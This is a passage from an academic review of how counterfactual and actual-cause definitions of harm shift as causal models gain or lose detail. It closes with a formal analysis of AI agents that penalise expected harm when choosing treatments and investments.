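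Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that the appropriate alternative is hard to specify and that we can avoid the difficulty by stating contrasts without singling one out. Norcross prefers to keep a single alternative because it sets the standard that an act has to meet. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks that neither approach rescues the comparative account, which he considers incompatible with the moral and prudential importance of harm. Norcross would partly agree, since he gives the concept of harm basically no role in fundamental moral thinking. But a court has to decide Bob's compensation, and a judge can't work out from a list of true comparisons which one should determine it.

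### Two files on one server

Dividing an outcome can change what caused it. Lee and Bareinboim describe a server that receives a file from Alice and then one from Bob. If only one of them had sent a file, that file would have appeared. Since both did, the result depends on whether the server's policy is to keep the first file ("lock"), the last ("overwrite"), or both ("merge").

| Policy | What appears | Without Alice | Without Bob | Who caused this result |
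|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Alice's file | Bob's file | Alice's file | Alice |
| Overwrite | Bob's file | Bob's file | Alice's file | Bob |
| Merge | Both files | Bob's file | Alice's file | Each of them |

If the model records only whether some file appears, all three policies have the same equation, in which a file appears if Alice or Bob sends one. Alice and Bob are then each a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition of causation, but only the two together are a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

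Now suppose that any file on the server takes up space that Carol needs. Her utility is 0 if a file appears and 1 if none does, and the default utility is 1. In the coarse model, Alice and Bob together harmed Carol, but neither did so alone. If we divide the outcome according to whose file appears, then under the lock policy Alice caused her own file to appear instead of Bob's. But Bob's file would have been just as bad for Carol, so H2 fails, and the finer model adds a cause without adding a harm.

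This is true in general for single events. Suppose a modeller divides an outcome into versions with equal utility and adds no other variables. H1 depends only on the utility of what happened. H2 and H3 depend only on the utilities we can reach by changing the event, with or without other variables held fixed. The division changes none of these utilities, so the event does harm in the finer model exactly when it does in the coarser one. Counterfactual harm doesn't change either, because its formula compares only utilities.

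The restriction on adding variables is necessary. The parent's choice between two equally bad losses counted as strict harm only in the model with a separate variable for each child's survival, because different values of a single outcome variable can't be held fixed separately.

The same restriction matters for Batman. Lee and Bareinboim's two ways of representing preemption, intermediate variables and a divided outcome, can both show that the heart attack caused something, but they lead to different judgments of harm. If the outcome is divided into "alive", "killed by a heart attack" and "killed by a cannonball", the heart attack alone did no harm, because without it the cannonball would have killed Batman, which is just as bad. If the model instead includes the intermediate variables S and K, the heart attack did strict harm. Both models describe the same events, and a modeller who wants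 to count the heart attack as harmful has to choose the one with the extra variables.

If the finer outcomes have different utilities, dividing a coarse outcome can change the judgment from no harm to harm. Suppose Alice's file leaves Carol with a utility of 0, but Bob's smaller file would have left her with 0.4. Under the lock policy, Alice alone did harm of 0.4. Now suppose Bob's file is the larger one, and Alice's file leaves Carol with 0.4 when Bob's would have left her with 0. Alice alone then did no harm. A coarse model with one utility for "some file appears" can't represent either situation.

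### How finely to describe a death

An old worry about dividing outcomes too far is that if the outcome includes every detail of how and when something happened, anything that affects one of those details is a cause. Suppose a patient dies five seconds after two o'clock, and would have died one second later if a nurse had not opened a window. Opening the window passes the but-for test for "death at exactly five seconds past two", even though the nurse didn't cause the patient's death in any ordinary sense.

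Lee and Bareinboim reply that this confuses the detail of the model with the detail of the question. Someone who asks why the patient died is contrasting death with survival, so death at any time counts as the same outcome. They draw on Jonathan Schaffer's view that a causal claim has the four-part form "one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another."

Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Striking a match causes a fire, but striking it at an angle of 37.2 degrees is too specific to cite as the cause. In Lee and Bareinboim's account, the modeller decides how specific the cause should be when choosing the values of the cause variable.

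Their reply works for a question that mentions an outcome, such as "Why did the patient die?", but "Did the nurse harm the patient?" doesn't mention one. In the formal definitions of harm, the contrast has to come from the utilities. If death has the same utility at any time that afternoon, opening the window did no harm, because it only replaced one outcome with another that was equally bad.

Suppose instead that utility rises with every second of life, from 0 at birth to 1 at age 100, and that the patient's utility is below the default. Each second then adds about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. H2 requires only that the alternative be better, however slightly, so the nurse strictly harmed the patient. Under the quantitative account of Beckers and colleagues, the amount of harm would be negligible, but the yes-or-no definition does not distinguish the nurse from someone who had shot the patient.

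A modeller could avoid this by rounding the utilities, for instance by counting only whole days of life. But a second can still change the verdict if the patient dies just before midnight and would otherwise have died just after it. The verdict would then depend on where the modeller divided one day from the next.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give hypothetical numbers for total cholesterol, whose two components have opposite effects on heart disease.

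| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor uses diet to raise a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium. The risk falls to 0.1 if the diet raises HDL and rises to 0.8 if it raises LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

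Let utility be 1 without heart disease and 0 with it, and let the default be to leave the patient's diet alone, in which case 60% of patients stay healthy. The limits on counterfactual harm that apply to any treatment then put the expected harm between 0 and 0.1 for a diet that raises HDL, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for one that raises LDL. These ranges don't overlap, so the two diets can't be equally harmful, whatever hidden types of patient there are, and no single figure for "raising total cholesterol to medium" can be right for both.

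Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways of answering a question about the effect of the coarse action:

- give the whole range of possible effects
- assign probabilities to the ways of carrying it out
- reply "can't tell"
- report just one of the possible effects.

They consider the last answer misleading, but a randomised trial would produce it. If every diet in the trial raised HDL, the estimated risk would be 0.1, and no one could tell from the data that another diet leads to a risk of 0.8.

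Assigning probabilities to the finer actions gives a single risk, but it may not be anyone's actual risk. In the population that Spirtes and Scheines imagine, about 27% of people with medium total cholesterol have high HDL and the other 73% have high LDL. If we weight the two diets in these proportions, as in a projected abstraction, the risk is about 0.61, which neither diet produces.

An action that someone can carry out in several ways need not be a problem. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a case in which heart disease depends only on the total, with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for low, medium and high. Both diets then lead to a risk of 0.3. But suppose high HDL also raises the risk of a second disease from 0.2 to 0.9. The effect on heart disease is the same under both diets, but the effect on the second disease depends on the diet. If the patient's utility depends on both diseases, there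 may again be no single answer to whether the action harms the patient.

An ordinary causal model can't include total cholesterol alongside its components, because we could then set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, which is impossible. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) solves this by adding a rule that the total must equal the sum of LDL, HDL and a third component, VLDL. Anyone who intervenes on the total must also say which components can depart from their usual equations.

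Suppose a patient has an HDL of 50, an LDL of 100 and a VLDL of 20, for a total cholesterol of 170, and we raise the total to 200. If only LDL can change, it rises to 130 and more plaque builds up in the arteries. If only HDL can change, it rises to 80 and there is less plaque. If all three can change, any combination that adds up to 200 is a solution. If none can, there is no solution.

In this framework, a claim about the result of an intervention is true if it holds in every solution. When all three components can change, the patient has more plaque in some solutions but not in others, so neither the claim that the patient would have more plaque nor the claim that the patient wouldn't is true. In this sense, a judgment of harm can fail to survive a change in detail. When there is no solution, both claims are trivially true, which is no more useful for judging harm.

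*Causal Models with Constraints* allows total cholesterol to stay in the model, but *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that there may be no adequate causal graph with only total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, but the paper argues that an arrow in either direction makes the model invalid.

### Ignorance and missing answers

We can tell a dissolved judgment from ordinary ignorance by asking whether someone who knew every value in the fine model could answer the question. If a patient's total cholesterol rose from low to medium, such a person could see whether HDL or LDL had risen, and so whether the risk had gone down or up. A doctor who doesn't know which one rose is missing a fact. We are also missing a fact about patient S if a hidden variable determines whether S would have lived without treatment.

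Suppose a patient with high HDL and high LDL complains that the doctor failed to bring total cholesterol down to medium. The patient's actual risk is 0.3. It would have been 0.1 if the doctor had lowered LDL and 0.8 if the doctor had lowered HDL, so doing nothing raised the risk compared with the first alternative and reduced it compared with the second. Because the doctor did neither, we can't tell from what happened to this patient which alternative the complaint refers to.

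A coarse default action therefore causes more trouble than a coarse description of what someone did. What the patient ate settles the details of the actual diet, but there may be no fact that settles the details of a diet the patient never followed. Evidence of what this doctor would have prescribed, or hospital guidelines specifying a diet that lowers LDL, could give the complaint a definite meaning, but only if the patient agreed that this was the intended comparison.

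### Concepts without a map

Adding up the components gives an exact map from the fine variables to total cholesterol. The difficulty is in going back from the total to the components. For some everyday concepts, there is no map even from the fine variables to the concept.

Besides civil wars and inflation, Beckers mentions being grateful, acting like an idiot and playing a game. He argues that the missing map is "not just a reflection of our ignorance", because speakers of the language have not made the decisions that would create one.

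Suppose that fighting in a country kills 900 people in a year, and that a militia burns down a shop. Whether a civil war harmed the shopkeeper depends partly on how we define "civil war", because condition AC1 requires that a cause actually occurred. There was a civil war if 500 deaths in a year are enough, but not if it takes 1,000. A complete list of the dead wouldn't settle this, since we already know how many people died.

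Vagueness does not always prevent a verdict. If the fighting had killed 50,000 people, there would have been a civil war by any reasonable standard. Beckers discusses a proposal by Mossé and colleagues to treat social constructs as abstractions, and notes that it assumes people have at least partly decided on the map. He sees room for combining a partial map with some remaining vagueness. A natural rule for this approach would be to accept a verdict of harm only if every reasonable way of completing the map gives that verdict.

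The shopkeeper can also avoid the vague concept of civil war by claiming that the militia's arson caused the harm, which is true whether or not there was a civil war. But if the shop's insurance excludes damage caused by civil war, the insurer's liability depends on that coarse concept, and more detail about the fire will not settle the claim until someone decides what counts as a civil war.

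## Proposals for settling which model's verdict counts

A court awarding compensation needs one verdict, but different models of the same events can give different ones. Some philosophers try to make causation independent of the model, while others try to work out which models are interchangeable or what standards a model must meet. One could also accept several models as legitimate or, most radically, give up the concept of harm.

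Three cases from the earlier discussion of intermediate steps make good tests. Each adds variables by a conservative extension, and each time the modified Halpern-Pearl definition then finds a new cause of death:

- **Batman.** In the coarse model, he dies if he has a heart attack or the cannonball hits him (D = H or C). We add S and K, for which of the two kills him, and the heart attack alone becomes a cause.
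- **The vitamin pill.** We add Z, for the vitamin in the patient's blood, with a false equation on which a patient with the vitamin but no pill would live.
- **The operation.** We add G, for whether the tumour is gone, to the model of the surgery that led to a fatal infection.

### Making causation independent of the model

In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) offers a theory whose verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes an inessential variable. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther defend a rival theory and describe Gallow's as perhaps their strongest competitor.

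*Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018), a draft of the theory, calls an exogenous variable "inessential" if we can replace it with its actual value and every remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. For example, a match lights if someone strikes it and there is oxygen. If there is oxygen, we can drop the oxygen variable, and the match lights whenever someone strikes it. If there is no oxygen, we can't drop the variable, because the match would never light under the remaining equation and striking it would seem irrelevant.

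Gallow holds that a correct model stays correct when inessential variables are removed, and wants a theory of causation that gives the same verdict in every correct model. An intermediate variable is inessential if it has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, the cause does not also act on that effect directly, and the equations can still produce every value without it. The current between a switch and a lamp is usually inessential.

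The but-for test meets this requirement, because removing an inessential variable never changes what would have happened to the others. But it fails in cases of preemption, and the usual repair is not model-invariant. Suppose a tax cut needs one more vote. Tammy is willing to vote yes if needed (W = 1), but Sammy decides to vote yes (N = 1), so she votes no. Sammy's vote is Y = N, Tammy's is T = W × (1 − N), and the tax cut passes if either of them votes yes.

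If we hold Tammy's vote (T) at 0 and set Sammy's decision (N) to 0, the tax cut fails, so Sammy's decision caused it to pass. But W is inessential because we can replace it with 1. Then T = 1 − N, which makes T inessential too. Once we remove both variables, we can't hold Tammy's vote fixed, so Sammy's decision no longer counts as a cause.

The added variables in the Batman and pill cases are essential, because S has two direct effects, K has two direct causes, and the pill acts on the outcome directly as well as through Z. Gallow also considers a model of the form D = H or C incorrect when one event preempts the other, because it gives both events the same role. So invariance allows the verdicts in these two cases to change. In the surgical case, G is inessential because it lies on a single route from the operation to survival, and the other route runs through the infection. The modified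 Halpern-Pearl definition therefore violates invariance in this case, where a surgeon's liability could depend on the verdict.

### Tracing a process

In *How to Trace a Causal Process* (2022), Gallow argues that equations and actual values are not enough to identify causes. In one story, an MI6 agent gives poison to a president's chef, and a CIA agent who sees this decides not to set off explosives. The president dies if poisoned or blown up. In another, a tornado destroys Aunt Em's house but also sends her into the storm cellar, and she survives if she is in the cellar or the house is intact. The two stories have equations of the same form, but the MI6 agent caused the president's death and the tornado did not cause Aunt Em to survive.

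Gallow says the difference is that some values are defaults. A default is roughly a state that persists if left alone, or one we would describe by saying nothing happened. The absence of an explosion is a default, but the destruction of a house is not.

To find out what an event caused, we replace it with an alternative and work forward through the equations. At each step, the variables we have changed take their new values, and the rest keep their actual ones. Three rules apply:

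- Each change must follow from all the changes we have already made to that variable's direct causes.
- If a change moves a variable towards its default, we must include it.
- We may leave other changes out. But if we include one, or start from one, we must include everything that follows from it until the effects come together again.

If Batman had not had the heart attack, S would change from 1 to 0. This change is towards the default, so we include it. K would change from 0 to 1, away from the default, so we may leave that change out. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The nurse who chose between two contaminated drip lines did not cause the patient's death. Neither line is the default, so we must include the changes in both, and the patient dies anyway.

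The pill is harder to classify. Without it, Z would change from 1 to 0. If the default is blood without the vitamin, we must include this change. The patient then still dies without the pill, so the pill is not a cause. But people normally have vitamins in their blood. If that is the default, we may leave Z at 1, and the pill caused the death. The verdict on the operation similarly depends on whether the default is a tumour that persists or a body without one.

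Under the rules in the 2018 draft, the pill counts as a cause whichever default we choose for Z, as long as death is not a default. Gallow notes that death may be a default if we take it for granted that someone has been poisoned, and one could say the same of an untreatable infection.

The 2022 theory gives up full invariance, for a reason Gallow illustrates with two games. In the first game, Fozzie and Harry have switches in different positions, and a million dollars will burn unless the positions match. Fozzie flips his switch to save the money, and Harry, who wants an explosion, flips his in response. Fozzie's flip seems to have made no difference. In the second, Kermit activates a bomb that burns the money, and Miss Piggy would have activated hers if he had not. Kermit clearly caused the fire. Yet if we remove the inessential variable for Miss Piggy's bomb, the two games have the same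 equations and defaults.

Gallow's theory therefore guarantees only that findings of causation survive when a modeller inserts a variable into a single link of a chain, or adds one that has no causes in the model. Inserting a variable can still reveal new causes. For single events, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition already has a stronger guarantee, which covers every conservative extension. So the case for Gallow's theory has to rest on its better verdicts in cases such as the nurse's.

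Those verdicts depend on how the modeller describes a backup. Suppose the model of the assassination has no variable for the explosives and instead records that the CIA agent called off the plot. Calling off a plot is an event, so when we suppose that there was no poison, we must also suppose that the plot went ahead. The president then dies in the explosion, and the MI6 agent is no longer a cause. Adding the explosives back restores the original verdict, even though every equation in the shorter model is true.

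### Equivalent models

In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) asks when two models agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share. Halpern's conservative extension requires only that interventions on the shared variables have the same results in both models. Beckers considers this too weak and proposes two conditions instead.

Structural equivalence requires that if changing one shared variable can change another through a chain of steps in one model, it can also do so in the other, both in general and in each context. The number of steps may differ. Functional equivalence requires the two models to have the same relations of sufficiency. Values are directly sufficient for a result if they guarantee it whatever the context and the other variables, and sufficient if a chain of such guarantees leads to the result.

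The two models of Batman fail both conditions. In the coarse model, being hit by the cannonball guarantees death. In the detailed model, being hit doesn't guarantee any value of K, because K also depends on S, so no chain of guarantees leads from the cannonball to death. The heart attack is also connected to death through a series of steps in the actual context of the detailed model, but not in the actual context of the coarse model. The models of the pill fail the structural condition because the pill is connected to death only when Z is present.

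Beckers notes that Gallow's conditions for removing a variable are enough for equivalence, so the two models of the operation are equivalent. Beckers also proposes that a definition of causation should give the same verdict in equivalent models. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does not, since under it the operation caused the death in only one of the two models.

We can use this approach to identify disagreements between models that result from a flaw in the definition, but not to choose between models that aren't equivalent.

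### Simplifying the model

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* defines causation using simpler models. If we are not sure that our model is complete, we can consider structural simplifications, in which we delete an arrow only if this leaves no other route between the two variables. The variable the arrow pointed to may then take any value it could have taken under some value of the variable the arrow came from. An event is an actual cause if, in at least one simplification that fits what happened, the outcome might have been different without the event.

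In the detailed Batman model, we can delete the arrow from K to D. Batman then dies if S = 1 and may live or die if S = 0. Without the heart attack he might have lived, so the heart attack is a cause. No simplification gives the same result for the cannonball. In the coarse model, we can delete either arrow, however, so each event is a cause by itself.

The argument for this definition is that claims about actual causes help people learn and communicate the structure of a model. This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about examples. The definition also improves on an earlier one by Beckers. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw her rock, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Adding a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate turns her failure to throw into a cause of the breakage under the earlier definition, but not under the new one.

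The drip lines illustrate Lee and Bareinboim's objection that this definition treats switches as causes. Once we delete the arrow from line 2 to death, the patient dies if fluid flows through line 1 and may live or die otherwise. The nurse's choice of line 1 then counts as a cause of death, because the simplification has discarded the fact that line 2 carries fluid whenever line 1 does not.

A similar calculation shows that the definition also fails the test that Beckers proposed in 2020, because its verdict on the operation depends on whether the model includes G. When G is included, we can delete the arrow from G to survival. A patient with an infection then dies, and one without may live or die. Without the operation there would have been no infection, so the operation is a cause of death. When G is left out, no simplification makes the operation a cause of death.

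The table gives the verdict on each event by itself, before and after the modeller adds the extra variables.

| Definition | Heart attack | Pill | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Not a cause, then a cause | Not a cause, then a cause | Not a cause, then a cause |
| Process tracing (2022) | Not a cause, then a cause | Not a cause, then depends on the default | Not a cause, then depends on the default |
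| Structural simplification | A cause in both | Not a cause, then a cause | Not a cause, then a cause |

### Choosing an apt model

We could also keep a definition that depends on the model and restrict which models may be used. Halpern and Hitchcock propose a guideline for cases of preemption: the model must show which event was the actual cause. This rules out the coarse Batman model, although all its equations are true. But we can apply the guideline only if we already know that one event preempted the other.

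Halpern and Hitchcock also advise against using logically related variables. The detailed model goes against this advice, because "the heart attack kills Batman" (S) entails that Batman dies (D). A modeller could avoid the problem by letting S record whether his heart stops and K whether he bleeds from the cannonball wound, since a dead body does not bleed to death.

McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even a model's accuracy depends on what we treat as possible. For a model to be accurate, philosophers usually require that the values of each variable exclude one another and cover all the alternatives, and that different variables represent distinct things. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two lamps. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so they belong in one variable. If we treat adding a wire as possible, both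 could be on, so they need separate variables.

The truth of an equation can also depend on which possibilities we consider. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things and lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we assume the factory still makes only those two colors, but false if the chip could have been crimson. McDonald calls such a range of possibilities a modal profile.

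Modal profiles give a good reason to reject Z. If we hold fixed that the pill is the only source of the vitamin, a patient can't have the vitamin without the pill, so Z should not be a separate variable. If other sources are possible, Z can be a separate variable, but the equation under which the patient lives is false. The pill did no harm in either case.

The operation example is different because G's equation is true. If only surgery could have removed the tumour, G should not be a separate variable, and the operation was not a cause of death. If tumours can also disappear without surgery, G is a legitimate variable, and under the modified definition the operation caused the death. The surgeon and the patient's family may disagree about which possibilities to consider even if they agree about everything that happened.

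Most theories count something as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. McDonald shows that this counts too many things as causes. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, biscuits are available only then, and nobody could get from one to the other in time. If we hold all this fixed, a model can treat eating biscuits and watering the plant as the only alternatives, and in that model eating biscuits caused the plant's death.

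We could instead require every apt model to agree. As Gallow points out, accepting a single model makes causation easy to establish and hard to rule out, while requiring all of them has the opposite effect. In a dispute about harm, accepting a single model favours the person who claims to have been harmed, and requiring agreement favours the person accused.

### Accepting several models

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept several models and use them to locate the disagreement. In the dispute over Bob's car, this separates two questions that a bare claim of harm to Bob would hide: which options the car had, and what an alert would have led to.

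This is pluralism about models, with a single definition of harm. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors also favour pluralism about actual causation, because no universal definition has emerged. If we accepted both kinds of pluralism, two people could disagree about harm while using the same model, and we could no longer explain their disagreement by comparing their models.

Pluralism about models also needs limits. The three detailed models of Batman's death are not equally legitimate, because only one describes what killed him. Z is also not legitimate if its equation is false. Pluralism is most plausible in cases like the operation, where no evidence about the patient could decide between the models.

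A court could still reach a verdict by adopting a rule of proof. If the rule required harm in every legitimate model, and the court accepted both the manufacturer's options and Bob's, Bob could lose, because there is no harm in the simplest two-option model. If harm in one model were enough, he would win, as long as he was right about his driving. The court can't use the models to choose between these rules, because the choice depends on who should bear the uncertainty.

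### Giving up harm

Bradley would replace harm with notions that raise fewer problems. One candidate is a comparison of how well off someone would have been under each alternative, which doesn't change under a conservative extension. In all three test cases, the person would have died even without the heart attack, the pill or the operation, so the difference in well-being is zero before and after the modeller adds variables. We can also compare Betty's rescue with each alternative without deciding whether it harmed her.

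The drawback is clearest if an assassin induced Batman's heart attack and someone else fired the cannonball. Neither made a difference to whether Batman died, so the comparisons give the same result for both, even though the assassin killed him and the cannonball hit him after he was dead. We could add a separate claim about who killed him, but that would again require a theory of causation and a choice of model.

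Giving up the word "harm" would also mean replacing it in law and medicine. A doctor's duty to do no harm would have to become a duty not to leave patients worse off than they would have been under some specified alternative. People would still disagree, but they would have to argue openly about which alternative to use, which may be an improvement.

### What an invariant theory of causation would settle

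For counterfactual harm, an invariant theory of actual causation would change nothing, because the formula does not depend on what the actual cause was.

For actual-cause harm, such a theory would affect only H2, the condition that the event caused a worse outcome rather than a better one. Process tracing fits H2 well because it starts from an event and an alternative and ends with an outcome and an alternative. It would also correct some verdicts that critics find implausible.

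When a parent must choose which of two children will live, neither choice is a default, so if we change the choice, we must change the fate of both children. The parent loses a child either way, so the choice did not harm the parent, whether or not each child has a separate variable. The verdict on the officer who watches a soldier drown also improves. Doing nothing is a default, so we must include the response of both sharpshooters. One of them would have shot the soldier during the rescue, so the officer's inaction did not cause the soldier's death.

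The same rules do not stabilise the verdict on Bob's car. If the model has a variable for whether the car hits the stationary vehicle, we may leave it at "no", because a collision would depart from the default. Steering into the fence then counts as harming Bob, but only by comparison with an escape that was never available. Without the variable, the only alternative is the worse crash, so steering into the fence does not count as harm. The variable is essential under Gallow's test, so the verdict could change when it is removed even under a fully invariant theory.

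Invariance also would not settle disputes about the default utility or about how finely to divide the outcomes. People can disagree about both even if they agree about what caused what. The two stories about Robin's golf clubs, for example, differ only in the default utility.

These theories also don't cover changes to the list of values a variable can take. Gallow's reductions remove whole variables and leave the values of the others unchanged. Beckers compares models through the variables they share, and leaves more general maps between their values for later work. So neither approach settles whether to add a gentle rescue to the ways of saving Betty.

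Standards for apt models address this question because they require a variable's values to cover all the alternatives. If Veronica could have rescued Betty gently, a model without that option is not apt. But McDonald's point about possibilities applies here too. The manufacturer's two options cover everything the car could have done if we hold its software fixed. Bob can reply that the manufacturer wrote the software, and that he is complaining about precisely its failure to alert him.

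## AI agents that weigh harm while their causal model changes

An AI agent could use a definition of harm to choose its actions. A change in its causal model could then alter what it does, as well as how we judge it.

### A penalty for harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

U is the utility of the person affected, and h is the counterfactual harm relative to the default action. The designer chooses λ, the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If λ is positive, it will give up some expected utility to avoid harm, and if λ is negative, it will give up some to cause harm.

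By the harm-benefit theorem, the penalty makes a unit of harm count 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. Since the default action does no harm relative to itself, the agent prefers another action to it when:

gain in expected utility > λ × expected harm

The two treatments have equal recovery rates, but one sometimes kills. That treatment has a gain of 0.3 and a harm of 0.1, so the agent gives it only if λ is below 3. The other never harms anyone, so it is worth giving at any λ.

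Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In an example from the same paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade can only help her, and it cancels the investment if its aversion to risk is high enough. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, and it makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so Alice could lose $2,000 where she would otherwise have lost $100.

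The trade does no harm because, in the assistant's model, the market behaves the same way with or without it. If the model instead drew a separate random return for each option, every option would keep its average and variance, but the trade would have an expected harm of about $52. An assistant with λ above 0.2 would then rather leave the investment alone than make the trade.

### Objectives without counterfactuals

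Training an agent on feedback that penalises harmful treatments would be simpler, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such method avoids harm in every environment. They call an objective factual if it is the average of a score that depends only on the action, the features of the case and the outcome that actually occurred. Standard machine learning uses factual objectives.

They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem has two main assumptions:

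- No hidden factor influences both the agent's action and the outcome.
- For the default action and two others, utility depends enough on the outcome. The best outcome of each action must be better than the worst outcome of each of the others.

Under these assumptions, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise can lead an agent maximising that objective to choose a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not help if the objective stays the same. By contrast, an agent that maximises V with a positive λ will not choose a strictly harmful action in any environment.

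The proof uses the same gap as the two models of patient S. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility and the same expected harm. We can change which patients do badly under the first action without changing how many do. In one version of the environment, they are mostly patients who would have done well under the default, so the first action is more harmful than the second. In another version, they are mostly patients who would have done badly anyway, so it is less harmful. A safe objective would have to rank the actions differently in the two versions, which a factual objective can't do because the outcome rates are the same in both.

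The theorem needs a qualification because its proof excludes the default action from the agent's choices. An objective that always rewarded the default would never be strictly harmful, since the default does no harm. But an agent with that objective would never improve on the default, so the theorem still matters for any agent that must sometimes depart from the default.

A bigger difficulty is that V is safe only if the agent calculates harm with the right causal model. The agent could not tell which of the two versions it was in from outcome rates, however much data it had. Richens and colleagues accept that the true model will often be unknown and suggest using the highest harm compatible with the data. The agent then never accepts a worse trade-off than its designer intended, but it may refuse good treatments. With recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the harm could be as high as 0.2, so an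 agent with λ above 1.5 would refuse even the treatment that never harms anyone.

Finer data can make such an agent more willing to treat patients. The more reassuring of the two blood markers discussed earlier divides patients into two groups. The treatment can't harm anyone in one group, and in the other it raises the recovery rate by 0.5, with a highest possible harm of 0.1. The agent therefore treats everyone at any λ below 5.

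### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues illustrate the penalty with the aripiprazole model. In points on a standard symptom scale, a patient's improvement at a daily dose a is:

improvement = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

The function f is a smooth curve that makes the benefit level off and then fall at high doses. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random, and ε is noise. Utility is the improvement, and the default action is a dose of zero. The researchers calculated V across a range of doses with λ set to 0, 10 and 100.

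The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Giving up 0.2% of the treatment effect halved the harm, and giving up 2% removed 90% of it.

These percentages correspond to small absolute changes, which we calculated from the published parameters. At 19.3 mg, the expected improvement is about 10.4 points, the expected harm is about 0.005 points, and about 0.4% of patients would have done better without the drug. At 17.3 mg, the expected improvement is 10.3 points and the expected harm is 0.001 points. The harm is so small that only a very large λ changes the dose much. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

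The harm also depends on the model's assumption that each patient's noise, ε, is the same with or without the drug and so cancels out of the comparison. If some of the noise differed between the two cases, the harm would be larger at every dose, though the average effects would be the same. The experiment is a calculation with a fitted formula, so it doesn't show how a trained agent would behave with patients.

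### Work since 2022

Richens and colleagues only sketched how to penalise harm over a sequence of decisions, which was to subtract λh from the agent's reward at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for sequential decisions with several ordered options. It compares an action with one that does worse on average. Given the current state, it measures both the share of people who would have done better under the second action and the expected loss.

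If an agent is penalised for harm at each step, the length of a step becomes another choice about the model's level of detail. Suppose that, compared with no surgery, an operation lowers a patient's utility by 0.1 in the first week and raises it by 0.5 in the second. There is no harm if one step covers both weeks, but there is a harm of 0.1 in the first week if each week is a separate step. The total gain is 0.4, so with weekly steps, an agent using the sketched approach would refuse to operate if λ were above 4, ignoring any discounting of later rewards.

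Another problem arises with more than two treatments. Sawant and Stensrud add weak antibiotics to their tuberculosis example. These cure a sixth of patients without side effects and leave the rest with a form of the disease that resists weak antibiotics. This form is worse than latent infection but better than extensively drug-resistant disease. Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment.

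An agent might adopt any treatment that is at least as likely to benefit a patient as to harm them, and then make that treatment its new default. In two steps, it could therefore go from no treatment to one that leaves most patients worse off than they would be with no treatment.

An agent that maximises V with λ at 0 or above cannot enter such a cycle. It leaves its default only for an action with higher expected utility, so it can never switch back to where it began. But it can get stuck if λ is positive. For example, if utility is an outcome's rank from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, and the agent keeps whichever one is its default.

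*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk, if they are defined over everything that would have happened under each option. Someone who sees only the actual outcomes may think the same preferences depend on which other options were available.

### When the agent's model improves

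The drug in the earlier example raises utility from 0.5 to 0.9 in one type of patient and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, equally common type. The coarse model has only the average utility with the drug, 0.6. The table shows what the agent does and the average utility of its patients.

| Agent's model and evidence | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse model | Treats everyone: 0.6 | Treats everyone: 0.6 |
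| Fine model, types look alike | Treats everyone: 0.6 | Treats nobody: 0.5 |
| Fine model, types can be told apart | Treats the first type: 0.7 | Treats the first type: 0.7 |

With the coarse model, the expected harm is 0, so the agent gives the drug at any λ. With the fine model, the gain is still 0.1, but the expected harm is also 0.1. If the agent can't tell the types of patient apart, it withholds the drug once λ exceeds 1. If it can tell them apart, it treats only the patients who gain.

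A designer who tested the agent with the coarse model would therefore see no difference between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. When the model improves, the agent with λ = 2 stops treating patients, although nobody has changed its aversion to harm. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad we think it is to harm half of the patients. Then telling the types apart is better however we weigh harm, because it raises average utility and removes the harm.

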